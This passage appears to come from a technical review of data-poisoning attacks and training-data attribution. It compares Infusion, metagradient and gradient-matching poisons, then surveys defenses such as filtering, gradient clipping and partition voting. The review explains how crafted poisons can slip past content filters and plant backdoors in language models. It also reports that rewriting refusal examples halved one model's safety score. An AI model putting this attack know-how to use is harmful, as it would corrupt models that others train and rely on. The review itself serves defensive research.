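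Poisons also transferred weakly between the ResNet and a simple convolutional network. Transfer was generally stronger from the convolutional network to the ResNet than in the other direction. For some pairs of classes, the target's probability rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for random noise. But Rosser and colleagues tested three images per pair and plotted the best result, so these figures are best cases.

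### Ciphers and children's stories

Rosser and colleagues next trained a transformer with about 4.8 million weights on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They tried to make the model use one shift when the prompt asked for another by altering 100 of the 30,000 examples. That is 0.33%, although the paper reports 0.03%.

For this test, Rosser and colleagues avoided the problem of discrete text by adding the changes directly to the token embeddings during training. Such changes can't be saved in a text file, and they say a real attacker couldn't use them. Even so, the model's answers didn't change. In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the attack raised the log-probability of the wrong shift it targeted by 2.24 relative to the correct shift. This was a larger increase than for any other wrong shift, but the model remained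 confident in the correct one.

The attack had more effect where the model already leaned toward the wrong answer. Small transformers often learn this kind of arithmetic by representing letters as points on circles. With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack did better when the two shifts differed by an even number, which shares a factor with 26. With 29 letters, a prime number, results were uniformly weaker. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies behavior the model has already learned.

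The last experiment used real text. They trained a model with about 8 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple children's stories, and tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". As in *Winter Soldier*, the attack represented each position as a distribution over the vocabulary, but it then chose the most likely token instead of sampling one. It changed about 19 tokens, a tenth of the text, in each of 100 stories, which made up 0.16% of the 64,000 stories the model saw in its last 1,000 training steps.

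The altered stories favored the chosen animal over the eight others not involved in the swap by a small but statistically clear margin. But the chosen animal overtook the original one at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. In the example that Rosser and colleagues print, the attack tried to make the model say "cat" in place of "bee" by deleting "cat" from a story and inserting "bee" and "hive", which is the opposite of what a person would do. They describe such edits as sometimes interpretable but do not explain why they would help.

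In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues judged that Infusion changes behavior reliably only in vision and that its effects fade with longer training. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation themselves. Luo and colleagues wrongly attribute the fading to transformers and language models, whereas Rosser and colleagues measured it on image classifiers. The effects on language models were already so weak after a short stretch of training that they had little room to fade.

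Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that influence functions may be more useful for choosing documents than for editing them. They fine-tuned four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, and used influence functions to find the 2.5% of examples most relevant to declining unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight in training had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their answers with refusals, or with attempts to answer, strongly changed the models' behavior in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. However, the rewritten answers openly demonstrate the behavior, and they make up more than ten times the share of the data that Infusion altered in its image and story experiments.

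### Distance from a production model

| | Dataset policy gradient | Infusion on stories |
|--|--|--|
| Gradient | Exact, through 1 to 96 training steps | Influence function with approximate curvature |
| Differentiates with respect to | Each example's weight | Each document's content |
| Poisoned text | New, written by a generator | Existing stories with about 19 tokens changed |
| Victim's training | Further training of a finished model | Last 1,000 steps of pretraining |
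| Poisoned share of that training | All or nearly all | 0.16% |

The dataset policy gradient had much stronger results on language models than Infusion, but exact gradients may not explain the whole gap. Its poisons made up nearly all of the text in the relevant stage of training, so there was little clean data to counteract them. Infusion's influence formula also estimates the weights the model would reach if training converged on the altered data, but its victims trained for only a small number of steps.

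Thrush and colleagues propose their method as a way for developers to give models useful abilities through synthetic training data, but warn that attackers could use it to plant specific biases. The nearest realistic case would be a developer who fine-tunes a public model on a dataset written entirely by the attacker. The attacker would have access to the model's weights but would need a good guess at the optimizer and length of training. Thrush and colleagues did not mix the GPT-2 poisons with clean text, and they tested longer training only for the language goals. Attacking a production model would also take much more compute, because the model would be far larger and each round of crafting requires training a copy of it and differentiating through that training.

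Rosser and colleagues present Infusion as a warning to defenders. They suggest that its edits could escape filters for harmful content, since the altered text needn't resemble the behavior it causes, and that a future version could calculate which edits would survive fine-tuning. But they write that "there is not good evidence" that their current attacks would survive full pretraining or the training that follows it. Explicit examples of the intended behavior are much more effective. Rosser and colleagues cite earlier work that used such examples, making up 0.001% of the pretraining data, to plant backdoors in language models that persisted through later alignment training.

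## What a successful attack shows about the accuracy of attribution

In the unrolled formula of the first section, the vector $A_{t+1}$ gives the effect of any change at step $t$ on the end of training. Attackers use it to calculate how to alter a pixel, and researchers use it to calculate how much a training example mattered, each multiplying it by a different derivative. Because both calculations rely on the same vector, a successful attack also tests attribution. The table compares eight attacks by how much of training the attacker differentiated, how they handled random seeds, what they could change and how large the effect was.

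| Attack | Training differentiated | Random seeds | Attacker may change | Effect |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Back-gradient on logistic regression | Whole run, 60 steps | One run | Pixels of added, mislabeled digits, just under 6% of the set | Test error almost doubled |
| Koh and Liang | None (implicit formula) | Convex training, so seeds hardly matter | One image, by less than a rounding step | 57% of targets misclassified |
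| MetaPoison | Two steps | Average over 24 networks, with restarts | 1% of images, up to 8 levels per pixel | 72% success on one target |
| Witches' Brew | None (gradient matching) | One network | 1% of images, up to 16 levels | 73–90% success on one target |
| Gradient Canceling | None (fixed bad weights) | Not considered | 2.5% of images, any valid pixels | Under 1 point of accuracy lost |
| Metagradient descent | Whole run | New seed every round | 2.5% of images, any valid pixels and labels | 14 points of accuracy lost |
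| Dataset policy gradient | 1 to 96 steps | Fixed pretrained weights | Nearly all the text | QR code in GPT-2's weights |
| Infusion on images | None (influence function) | Victim resumes from the attacker's weights | 0.22% of images, bounded pixels | Target class predicted in 37% of cases, up from 10% |

The effect does not grow steadily with the amount of training the attacker differentiates, because the attacks have different goals. Changing one prediction is far easier than lowering accuracy on 10,000 test images, and an attacker who writes nearly all the text has little clean data to overcome. Only Gradient Canceling and metagradient descent share a dataset, a budget and a rule about valid pixels, because Engstrom and colleagues ran both. On that task, metagradient descent, which differentiated the whole run, did more than ten times as much damage.

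### From attack success to accurate gradients

The argument from attacks to attribution is that optimizing against a wrong estimate of the data's effect would fail. In the metagradient attack, the poisons start as ordinary training images, and every later change follows the sign of a computed gradient. Let $g_i$ be the true slope of the validation loss with respect to the attacker's $i$-th number, $\hat g_i$ the computed slope, and $\alpha$ the size of each change. To first order, one round raises the loss by

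$$\alpha \sum_i g_i\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i).$$

This sum is largest when every sign is right. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel. With 3 million terms of similar size, the sum is then typically about 1/1,700 of its maximum and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Crude damage to the data would not explain a 14-point loss in accuracy either, since even large numbers of mislabeled digits barely hurt the networks in Lu and colleagues' tests. The computed gradients must therefore have contained information about how training responds to the data.

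A second part of the argument, that weaker approximations failed at the same task, is less secure. Gradient Canceling doesn't estimate how data affects a training run, and the limit on pixel values may have weakened it. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, under different conditions, attacks based on implicit differentiation and gradient matching each lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by about 6 points at a 3% budget, so approximate gradients do some damage on this task.

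A better comparison would change only the gradient. Thrush and colleagues came close when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent in the surrogate's training. This made their method much less effective, though not useless. Their experiment also tests attribution more directly than the image attacks do, because the generator's rewards are derivatives with respect to the weights of training examples, the same quantities that attribution uses.

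### Predicting the effect of deleted data

MAGIC tests the accuracy of metagradients without an attack. Ilyas and Engstrom computed the metagradient of one trained model's loss on one test example with respect to the weight of every training example. They then compared the metagradient's predictions with the results of retraining.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, 1% of the examples.
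2. For each subset, predict the loss after deletion by subtracting the metagradient entries of the deleted examples from the original loss.
3. Retrain the model without the subset, using the same initial weights and data order, and measure the loss.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses over all the subsets, and average it over many test examples.

Researchers call the result the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means the predictions rank all the retrained models correctly, and guessing gives a score near 0.

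For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the images, while the older methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions and tested on knowledge questions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing. The older methods included EK-FAC, the approximate influence function used in Infusion, and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients from several trained models.

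A rank correlation does not show whether the predicted changes are the right size, so Ilyas and Engstrom also plotted predicted against measured losses for randomly chosen test examples. MAGIC's predictions matched the measured losses without rescaling. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them for the same plot.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, which Ilyas co-wrote, measured MAGIC's accuracy again with 300 retrained models for each of ten seeds. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5%. On a language model of 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 at both removal levels. The language model started from pretrained weights, while the image network trained from scratch, which may explain why the language model's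 response to missing data was closer to linear.

The gap between MAGIC and the older methods is partly due to the test. Ilyas and Engstrom retrain with the original seed, so the measured losses include quirks of that run, and MAGIC follows the run step by step. A method that perfectly predicted the average effect over all seeds would still score lower because it missed these quirks. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise split a prediction's error into a reducible part and a part caused by the randomness of training, which fixing the seed removes.

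MAGIC's scores also measure predictions for random deletions. Helpful and harmful examples in a random 1% of the data partly cancel, so deleting them causes only a modest total change. A poisoner alters many examples in the same harmful direction, which moves training much farther from the original run. The scores do not measure how well one gradient predicts such a change. The attacks provide some evidence, but only about the direction of the change.

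### Direction and size

An attack can succeed with a much less accurate gradient than MAGIC's. If 55% of the gradient's signs are right, and errors are as likely on large entries as on small ones, each round makes a tenth of the progress it would with perfect signs. The attacker can make up for this with more rounds. A successful attack therefore shows that clearly more than half of the signs were right, but many could still have been wrong.

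Recomputing the gradient after every round also helps the attacker, because an error in predicting the size of one change does not carry over into the next, whereas attribution has to predict the whole effect of a deletion from a single gradient.

The one-weight model from the first section shows the difference. It has two examples with honest labels, and the victim stops after two steps. The exact metagradient with respect to the second example's weight is −0.0625, so the linear prediction is that deleting the example will raise the validation loss by 0.0625. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.127. The sign is enough for an attacker to choose the right direction, but a researcher who reported 0.0625 as the example's contribution would be reporting about half the actual effect. In a large dataset, each example is a much smaller part of the total, and a linear prediction is usually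 more accurate.

Accuracy-degrading attacks also test a narrower quantity than attribution estimates. The attacker follows the gradient of the average loss on a batch of validation images, which takes a single backward pass through training to compute. A method could estimate this average well and still do badly on most individual images. For example, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* approximated the influence of all the CIFAR-10 training images on 500 test images with 100 backward passes instead of 500. One method reproduced the full table of influences with a relative error of 16% but scored 0.34 at predicting the effect of deleting 1% of the data. Another had a relative error of 78% but scored 0.45. The test images with the largest influences dominate the error, while the score counts every test image equally.

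Attributing individual predictions takes much more computation than computing one attack gradient, because each test example requires its own metagradient. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, an exact metagradient takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for the CIFAR-10 network.

### Attacks that succeed with a rough gradient

MetaPoison and Witches' Brew are weaker evidence for accurate attribution, because both can change a network's prediction on a chosen image without accurately modeling its training run.

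A single successful attack is weak evidence that the gradient used to craft it was accurate, as a rough comparison of success rates shows. Gradient matching succeeds 45% of the time under the strict benchmark described earlier and 90% of the time in its original setting. Even if a perfect gradient made every targeted attack succeed, a success would be only 2.2 times as likely with it as with gradient matching under the strict benchmark, and 1.1 times as likely in the original setting.

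Infusion's success on images is also weak evidence that influence functions accurately describe a full training run, because its victims resumed training from the attacker's own saved weights.

Lowering accuracy on all test data is a harder test, so the metagradient attack provides most of the support for the argument, although it is a single attack on one small network and one dataset.

### Smooth training

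Both MAGIC and the metagradient attack require metasmooth training. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that without it, attribution methods that add up a separate contribution from each example, as nearly all do, cannot predict the effect of changing the data.

The score of 0.96 therefore applies to an adjusted training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler adjustment, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting weights as the starting point. They found that this made the rest of the run smooth, but the metagradient then covers only the data that the model sees after that point.

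The poisons crafted on a smooth victim did about 70% as much damage to an ordinary one. This suggests that the large effects of data are similar in smooth and ordinary training, so a smooth copy might help attribute an ordinary model's behavior. But the attack altered 1,000 images toward a single goal. Attribution usually concerns the smaller effects of unaltered examples, and the irregular response of ordinary training could easily hide those.

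### One run or many

MAGIC's scores show that a metagradient can accurately describe one fixed run, but not whether the description holds for a run with a different seed. An attacker needs poisons that work on a run with an unknown seed. The metagradient attack succeeded on new seeds, so part of the data's effect must be common to different runs.

The part of the gradient that runs share can be small in any one run. Over $R$ rounds, each with a new seed, the shared part adds up roughly in proportion to $R$, while the parts specific to each run point in unrelated directions and add up only in proportion to $\sqrt{R}$. After 100 rounds, a shared part one-fifth the size of the run-specific part would be about twice as large in the total. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that rankings of training text hardly agreed between runs of a language model. Ilyas and Engstrom point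 out that a researcher can also estimate the average effect by averaging metagradients over many seeds, though each seed requires a full calculation.

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by volunteers who add material on animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a Llama model of about one billion weights on 118 of the edited passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, and ran MAGIC with five seeds, each giving a different data order. In every order, the ten passages with the most influence on questions about animal welfare were all edits. On general questions about the same companies and people, edits made up four to six of the top ten, as chance would predict. But the ranking of individual passages changed from one order to another, and the most consistent passage they name was in the top ten in four of the five orders.

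The finding about the group is not surprising, since text on animal welfare should help a model predict other text on animal welfare more than random articles do. Brazilek and colleagues, two of whom work for animal-advocacy groups, acknowledge that they had no control passages on the same topic by other writers. Their check within each run is also less informative than it looks. They removed five subsets of the data and found a perfect rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses. The chance of guessing the order of five subsets correctly is 1 in 120, while they report a probability below $10^{-23}$, although all ten runs passed. The check also retrains with the same seed, so it cannot show whether another seed would give a different ranking. They acknowledge this and used five seeds for that reason.

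### Influence as a statistical test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, build the randomness of training into the definition of influence. To show the problem, they trained a small network on part of MNIST in two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the same class. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. This may be correct for someone studying one run, because the order does change an example's effect, but an unstable score is a poor guide for deciding whether to delete the image before training again.

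Their definition compares two collections of training runs, one with a group of examples and one without it. The group is influential if it is easy to tell from a model's loss on a test example which collection the model came from. If the two collections look alike, the effect of deleting the group can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between runs.

Any test of this kind trades false alarms against missed detections, so a full description of influence is a curve. Panda and colleagues illustrate why an average is not enough. Suppose deleting one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who trains once should prefer to delete the first, and a developer who trains many times and keeps the best model should prefer to delete the second. An attacker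 who minimizes the average loss over seeds would treat the two as equal.

Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, the curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $\mu$ apart. The number $\mu$ then measures influence, and its sign gives the direction. At $\mu = 1$, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the missing examples 26% of the time, and at $\mu = 3$ it detects them 91% of the time. If each of $k$ steps has influence $\mu$, the whole run has influence at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$, so 10,000 steps with an influence of 0.01 each have a total influence of at most 1.

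Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the algorithm estimates it from one. At each step, it compares the gradient of the test loss with the gradients of batches that do and do not contain the examples. The scores it selects agree much more closely across data orders than those of the older methods. Unlike a metagradient, however, the estimate is built from the effects of single steps and does not account for how later training strengthens or erases them. Better agreement between runs also does not prove that the scores are right, since a method that gave every example the same score in every run would agree perfectly.

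### Reweighting and rewriting

Attribution estimates how the model would change if a training example counted more, less or not at all. Most poisoning attacks instead change the example's contents, which can have a very different effect. In the one-weight model trained to convergence, deleting one of two honest examples changes nothing, while changing its label to 0 halves the model's weight. Changing an example with a low influence score can therefore still do harm.

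Luo and colleagues found this pattern when fine-tuning language models. In one test, they ranked the training examples of a 7-billion-weight model by their estimated effect on its refusal of harmful requests. They then either deleted the 2.5% that most supported refusal or rewrote the answers in them to comply with the requests, and trained again. With its original data, the model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a benchmark on which a higher score means safer behavior. Deleting the chosen examples lowered the score to 0.83, less than deleting random ones did (0.81). Rewriting the chosen examples lowered it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random ones.

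The scores therefore helped to find good places to intervene, but they did not predict the effect of deleting examples, which is what they are supposed to describe. Varying the weight of the chosen examples also gave no consistent relation between dose and response. The advantage of rewriting chosen examples over random ones was uneven too. On a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, rewriting random examples lowered the result from 0.79 to 0.35, nearly as far as rewriting the chosen ones (0.33).

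Luo and colleagues say that rewriting should not count as a test of the influence formula, because it gives the example a new training gradient that the formula does not include. The success of rewriting is therefore no evidence that the influence scores were accurate. The same caution applies to the image attacks, except that an attacker who uses metagradients computes the derivative with respect to the content itself, so the attack's success does test that derivative.

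Deleting data can also fail for reasons other than bad scores. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing examples of a habit, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid, often changed little after fine-tuning. They tried many standard attribution methods for choosing the examples. A model may learn such a habit from many sources at once, so it can still pick up the habit after one source is removed. The results are not settled. A commenter on the post ran a quick replication with the AI model Claude and found that removing bold type from the right data did help, but the replication also failed to reproduce the difference in bold formatting that the experiment started from.

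These negative results mostly concern approximations. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which did no better than chance when Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on a fine-tuned Gemma model. Exact metagradients predicted the effects of random deletions on the same model almost perfectly. The approximation could therefore explain why the two studies differ, but so could their measurements. Ilyas and Engstrom predicted a loss, while Luo and colleagues counted how often a model declined to answer, and a small change in loss need not change what a model writes.

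Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, blame the errors of influence functions on the linear approximation itself and on the assumption that training has converged. They avoid both by training small add-ons to a finished model, each of which imitates the effect of training on one subset of the data, and then working out which examples account for the differences. They report that their method had the highest linear datamodeling score of those they compared for pretraining language models. It still assumes that the effects of examples add up. The paper also describes the add-ons as fitted to actual retraining, but the procedure it describes uses no retrained models. If the result holds, it is possible to improve on influence functions without following the training run.

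### What each side can conclude

The attacks support the claim that trajectory-aware attribution can find the direction of an effect. When training is smooth, a metagradient through the whole run points the right way for large, coordinated changes to the data, and part of that direction holds on new seeds. The evidence that attribution can also predict the size of an effect has to come from MAGIC, and it covers small random deletions in a single run.

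The attack's success still leaves room to doubt most attribution scores computed for language models. These scores usually come from approximations at the final weights of a model trained in the ordinary way, and the metagradient attack tested neither those approximations nor a model trained that way. Attacks also don't depend on ranking individual examples correctly, which is necessary to identify the document behind a particular answer. But the attack lowered the victim's accuracy by 14 points, which it could not have done if the effect of training data were too irregular to compute.

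Running the CIFAR-10 attack once with exact metagradients and once with influence functions, with the same budget, seeds and number of rounds, would help show whether a successful attack is evidence of accurate attribution. If the attack with influence functions did nearly as much damage, success at poisoning would be little evidence of either method's accuracy.

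## What the attacks mean for defenders

Crafting poisons with gradients takes more preparation than flipping labels or writing misleading documents. The attacker needs data like the victim's, a good guess at the training recipe, compute for surrogate models, and a way to get the finished poisons into the training set unaltered. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. The experiments relax some of these requirements but not others.

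| The attacker needs | How far experiments have relaxed the need |
|--|--|
| The random seed | Fully for images, where attacks succeed on seeds drawn after crafting |
| The training recipe | Partly, since poisons keep some effect on other architectures and on less smooth training |
| The rest of the training data | Slightly, since gradient matching worked on a random half of the attacker's own dataset |
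| Compute | A few GPU-hours for gradient matching, but a full training run and more in every round for metagradients |
| Placement | Hardly at all |

Researchers usually copy poisons directly into the training set, but developers may resize and compress web images and filter out low-quality documents before training. Some poisons would not survive these steps. Saving Koh and Liang's altered photographs as ordinary image files removes the poison, and an off-the-shelf classifier rated every poison in *Winter Soldier* as low-quality text.

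### Hand-written poisons

An attacker may not need gradients to put a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, and 250 were enough at every model size. Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary with the same title, point out that the largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest.

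The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the poisoned share as 0.00016% of the data, or about 400,000 tokens if that refers to the largest dataset. *Winter Soldier* used about 150,000 tokens of gradient-crafted text in its main comparison, so crafting did not reduce the absolute amount of poison by much, although the models and goals were different.

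Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the backdoors are simple and trigger low-stakes behaviors. The Decoder adds that attackers still need access to the training data and a backdoor that survives the defenses applied after training.

A constant number of poisons is not enough for every attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a universal backdoor failed when attackers poisoned less than about 5% of the human-preference data used to align a model. With images, Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set while keeping the percentage of poisons fixed. A clean-label backdoor attack became stronger, as expected if the number of poisons matters, but a feature-space attack became weaker.

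The effect on a model's general quality depends on the share of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number.

This contradicts the simplest theory. Under the implicit formula, mixing in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of poison shifts the weights by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the difference between the poison's training gradient and the clean data's. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to the square of a small shift, and the exponent $a$ should be 2. Removing nine-tenths of the poison would then cut the damage a hundredfold, compared with only sixteenfold if the exponent were, say, 1.2.

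Halder and colleagues explain exponents below 2 with a solvable model in which rare examples carry much of the information, but they call its extension to language models a hypothesis. The measured exponent also changed during training and rose with model size, so a developer who measures the damage in a small model can't assume that the same rule holds for a large one.

### When gradients add to the threat

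An attacker gains little from crafting poison with gradients if they can publish text that openly shows the behavior they want and later put the trigger into a prompt. Crafting would require a surrogate model and a guess at the victim's training recipe, while hand-written documents require neither. In pretraining, differentiating through a whole run at production scale would also take far more compute than writing 250 documents.

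Gradients matter more when the attacker can't choose the labels or alter the picture that the finished model will see. A person who puts photographs on the web doesn't control their labels and may not be able to alter that picture. Witches' Brew works under both restrictions. Gradients also matter when the goal is to damage a deep network broadly, because simply adding mislabeled data does little.

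Defenders who read the training data for signs of the target behavior can miss an attack. For example, the rephrased articles gave no hint that training on them would draw a QR code in GPT-2's weights. The most exposed victim is probably someone who fine-tunes a public model on a stranger's dataset, because the attacker then has the starting weights and writes all the data.

### Filtering outliers

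The most common defense is to remove abnormal-looking examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters on linear classifiers. One filter drops examples far from the average of their class, and another drops those far from their nearest neighbors. The others use an example's position between the two class averages, its loss under a model trained on all the data, or how far it lies outside the data's main directions of variation.

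Koh and colleagues found that the filters defeated every existing attack they tried. They then designed attacks that took the filters into account, again as a bilevel problem. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a dataset of film reviews.

A filter compares each example with the rest of the data, which includes the other poisons. Examples that would look odd alone can look normal as a group, so a filter suited to random errors may miss coordinated ones. Koh and colleagues' attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, so the result is a worst case, though they report that the attacks remained strong without the test set.

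They also warn that stronger regularization can make a model more vulnerable, because a model that can't fit both the clean data and the poisons has to compromise between them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found in 2020 that regularization gave partial protection. The two findings are compatible, since the victim in the 2020 work used trusted data to readjust the regularization strength after the poisoning.

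Regression models have the same weakness. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing defenses fail against attacks optimized to balance damage against the risk of detection.

Clean-label poisons are even harder to filter because each one looks normal by itself. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defenses applied during training are largely ineffective against them. The metagradient attack of 2025 should be easier to notice, since it could change pixels without limit and assign an image to several classes at once. A pipeline that accepts only one class per image would prevent the attacker from using multi-class labels.

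### Strong data augmentation

Augmentation changes the pixels that the attacker adjusted, but it is part of the training recipe, so an attacker can copy it. Geiping and colleagues restored most of gradient matching's success by applying the same transformations during crafting.

Stronger augmentation has had mixed results. In tests by He and colleagues, training on blended pairs of images gave some protection against gradient matching, but more than half of the attacks still worked. Masking out random patches gave less protection.

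*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) combines augmentation with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The penalty discourages sharp changes in the model's output when an image changes slightly. It also makes the training data harder to fit, so the paper recommends longer training to keep accuracy high.

The paper claims to present the first neural networks immune to data poisoning, but its theory covers only clusters of mislabeled poisons in kernel ridge regression, a simplified model of very wide networks. Gradient-crafted poisons with correct labels need not form such clusters.

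### Clipping and noising gradients

A defender can also limit how strongly any one example pulls on the weights. Differentially private training, which developers originally designed to protect personal data, shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to at most a length $C$ and adds random noise before the weights change. For a batch of $B$ examples, the step uses

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big\{1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big\} + \text{noise}\right),$$

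where the size of the noise is a chosen multiple of $C$.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested this because poisons tend to have longer gradients than clean examples. They set aside the privacy guarantee and chose settings by how well those settings stopped poisoning. In the targeted tests below, a trained model continued training on data that included feature-collision poisons. The last column gives the share of the clean model's accuracy that the victim lost.

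| Victim and attack | Defense | Success without defense | Success with defense | Accuracy lost |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Logistic regression on purchase records, one poison | Clipping | 47% | 9% | Under 10% |
| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10, one poison | Clipping | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10, one poison | Clipping and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Logistic regression on purchase records, several poisons | Clipping | 100% | Over 94% | About 1% |
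| Logistic regression on purchase records, several poisons | Clipping and strong noise | 100% | 7% | 75% |

Clipping each example's gradient works tolerably against a single poison but badly against several, because it limits the influence of each example and the attacker can respond by adding more. As Hong and colleagues tightened the limit, the average number of poisons needed rose from about one to about five. Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the attack but left the model nearly useless.

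Clipping also had mixed results against indiscriminate attacks. When the training data contained 40% as many randomly mislabeled images as clean ones, clipping cut a logistic regression's relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger optimized attack, clipping didn't help, and one setting raised the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Those poisons included 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat. A filter that removes duplicates would have caught the copies, so using one alongside clipping would be sensible.

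These results suggest that clipping would not stop gradient-crafted poisons, because they work as a group. At a 2.5% budget, a batch of 250 images contains about six poisons. Clipping limits their share of the summed gradient lengths to roughly their share of the batch, but their gradients can all point the same way while the clean gradients partly cancel.

Hong and colleagues also found that training with clipping and noise can give some protection during later fine-tuning. They trained a logistic regression this way, then updated it in the ordinary way on poisoned data. Single-poison attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 47% against a model trained normally throughout. The publisher of a base model could therefore give some protection to the people who fine-tune it, but with several poisons the attack still succeeded every time.

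### Isolated points and voting models

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* found that only a few of the poisons in a set make the attack succeed, and it bases its defense on this. An effective poison's gradient resembles the target's, so it differs from those of other images in the poison's class. The defense therefore drops examples in sparse regions of gradient space during training. It substantially reduced the success of gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope. An indiscriminate attack has no single target to match, so its poisons need not stand out in this way.

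Koh and colleagues' filtering experiments, the clipping experiments and the isolated-point experiments all came before the 2025 metagradient attack. There seems to be no published test of these defenses, or of strong augmentation, against that attack.

Certified defenses don't need to be tested against each new attack, because their guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit. Deep partition aggregation splits the training set into separate groups, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Each added example goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose a defender splits 50,000 images into 250 groups of 200, and on one test image 150 models vote "bird" while the runner-up gets 60 votes. An attacker has to switch at least 45 models from "bird" to the runner-up to produce a tie, so 44 added images can't change the answer, however the attacker crafted them.

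The guarantee no longer holds when an attacker can alter many images. The metagradient attack altered 1,000, enough to reach all 250 groups. Each model also learns from only 200 images, so the vote is less accurate than a single model trained on the full dataset. For a language model, the defender would have to pretrain hundreds of models, and the smallest successful poison sets in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained 250 documents.

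Other certificates limit how the attacker may change each example. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, in which each change must stay small, from unbounded ones, in which the attacker can add anything. A certificate for small pixel changes could apply to Witches' Brew but not to the metagradient attack, whose poisons could be any valid images.

### Secrecy and rough training

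A developer can easily keep the training recipe and random seed secret. A secret seed gives no real protection against the image attacks, since MetaPoison, Witches' Brew and metagradient descent all succeeded on seeds the attacker had not seen. A secret architecture helps somewhat, because poisons sometimes transfer poorly between networks. But an attacker can partly overcome this by crafting the poisons on several surrogate networks, and MetaPoison occasionally worked against a commercial service that revealed nothing about its training.

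Keeping the training data secret may help defenders. Attackers in the image experiments had either the victim's dataset or a random part of it, so the tests give little evidence about attackers who guess wrong about where the victim will collect data. For language models, keeping the optimizer secret might also help, since Thrush and colleagues' poisons were much weaker when computed by differentiating through a different optimizer from the victim's. But many people fine-tune public models with standard settings, so they have little left to keep secret.

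Defenders also can't rely on making training hard to differentiate, for example by choosing an architecture with low metasmoothness. An attacker would get useless metagradients from the victim's own procedure, but could craft the poisons on a smooth surrogate instead. Poisons made this way did about 70% as much damage to an ordinary victim. Gradient matching doesn't differentiate through the training run, so this defense wouldn't stop it either.

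A developer who made training rough to block these attacks would also lose exact attribution methods such as MAGIC, which need smooth training and are good tools for tracing bad behavior to its source. The attacker could work around the roughness.

### Ranking examples by influence

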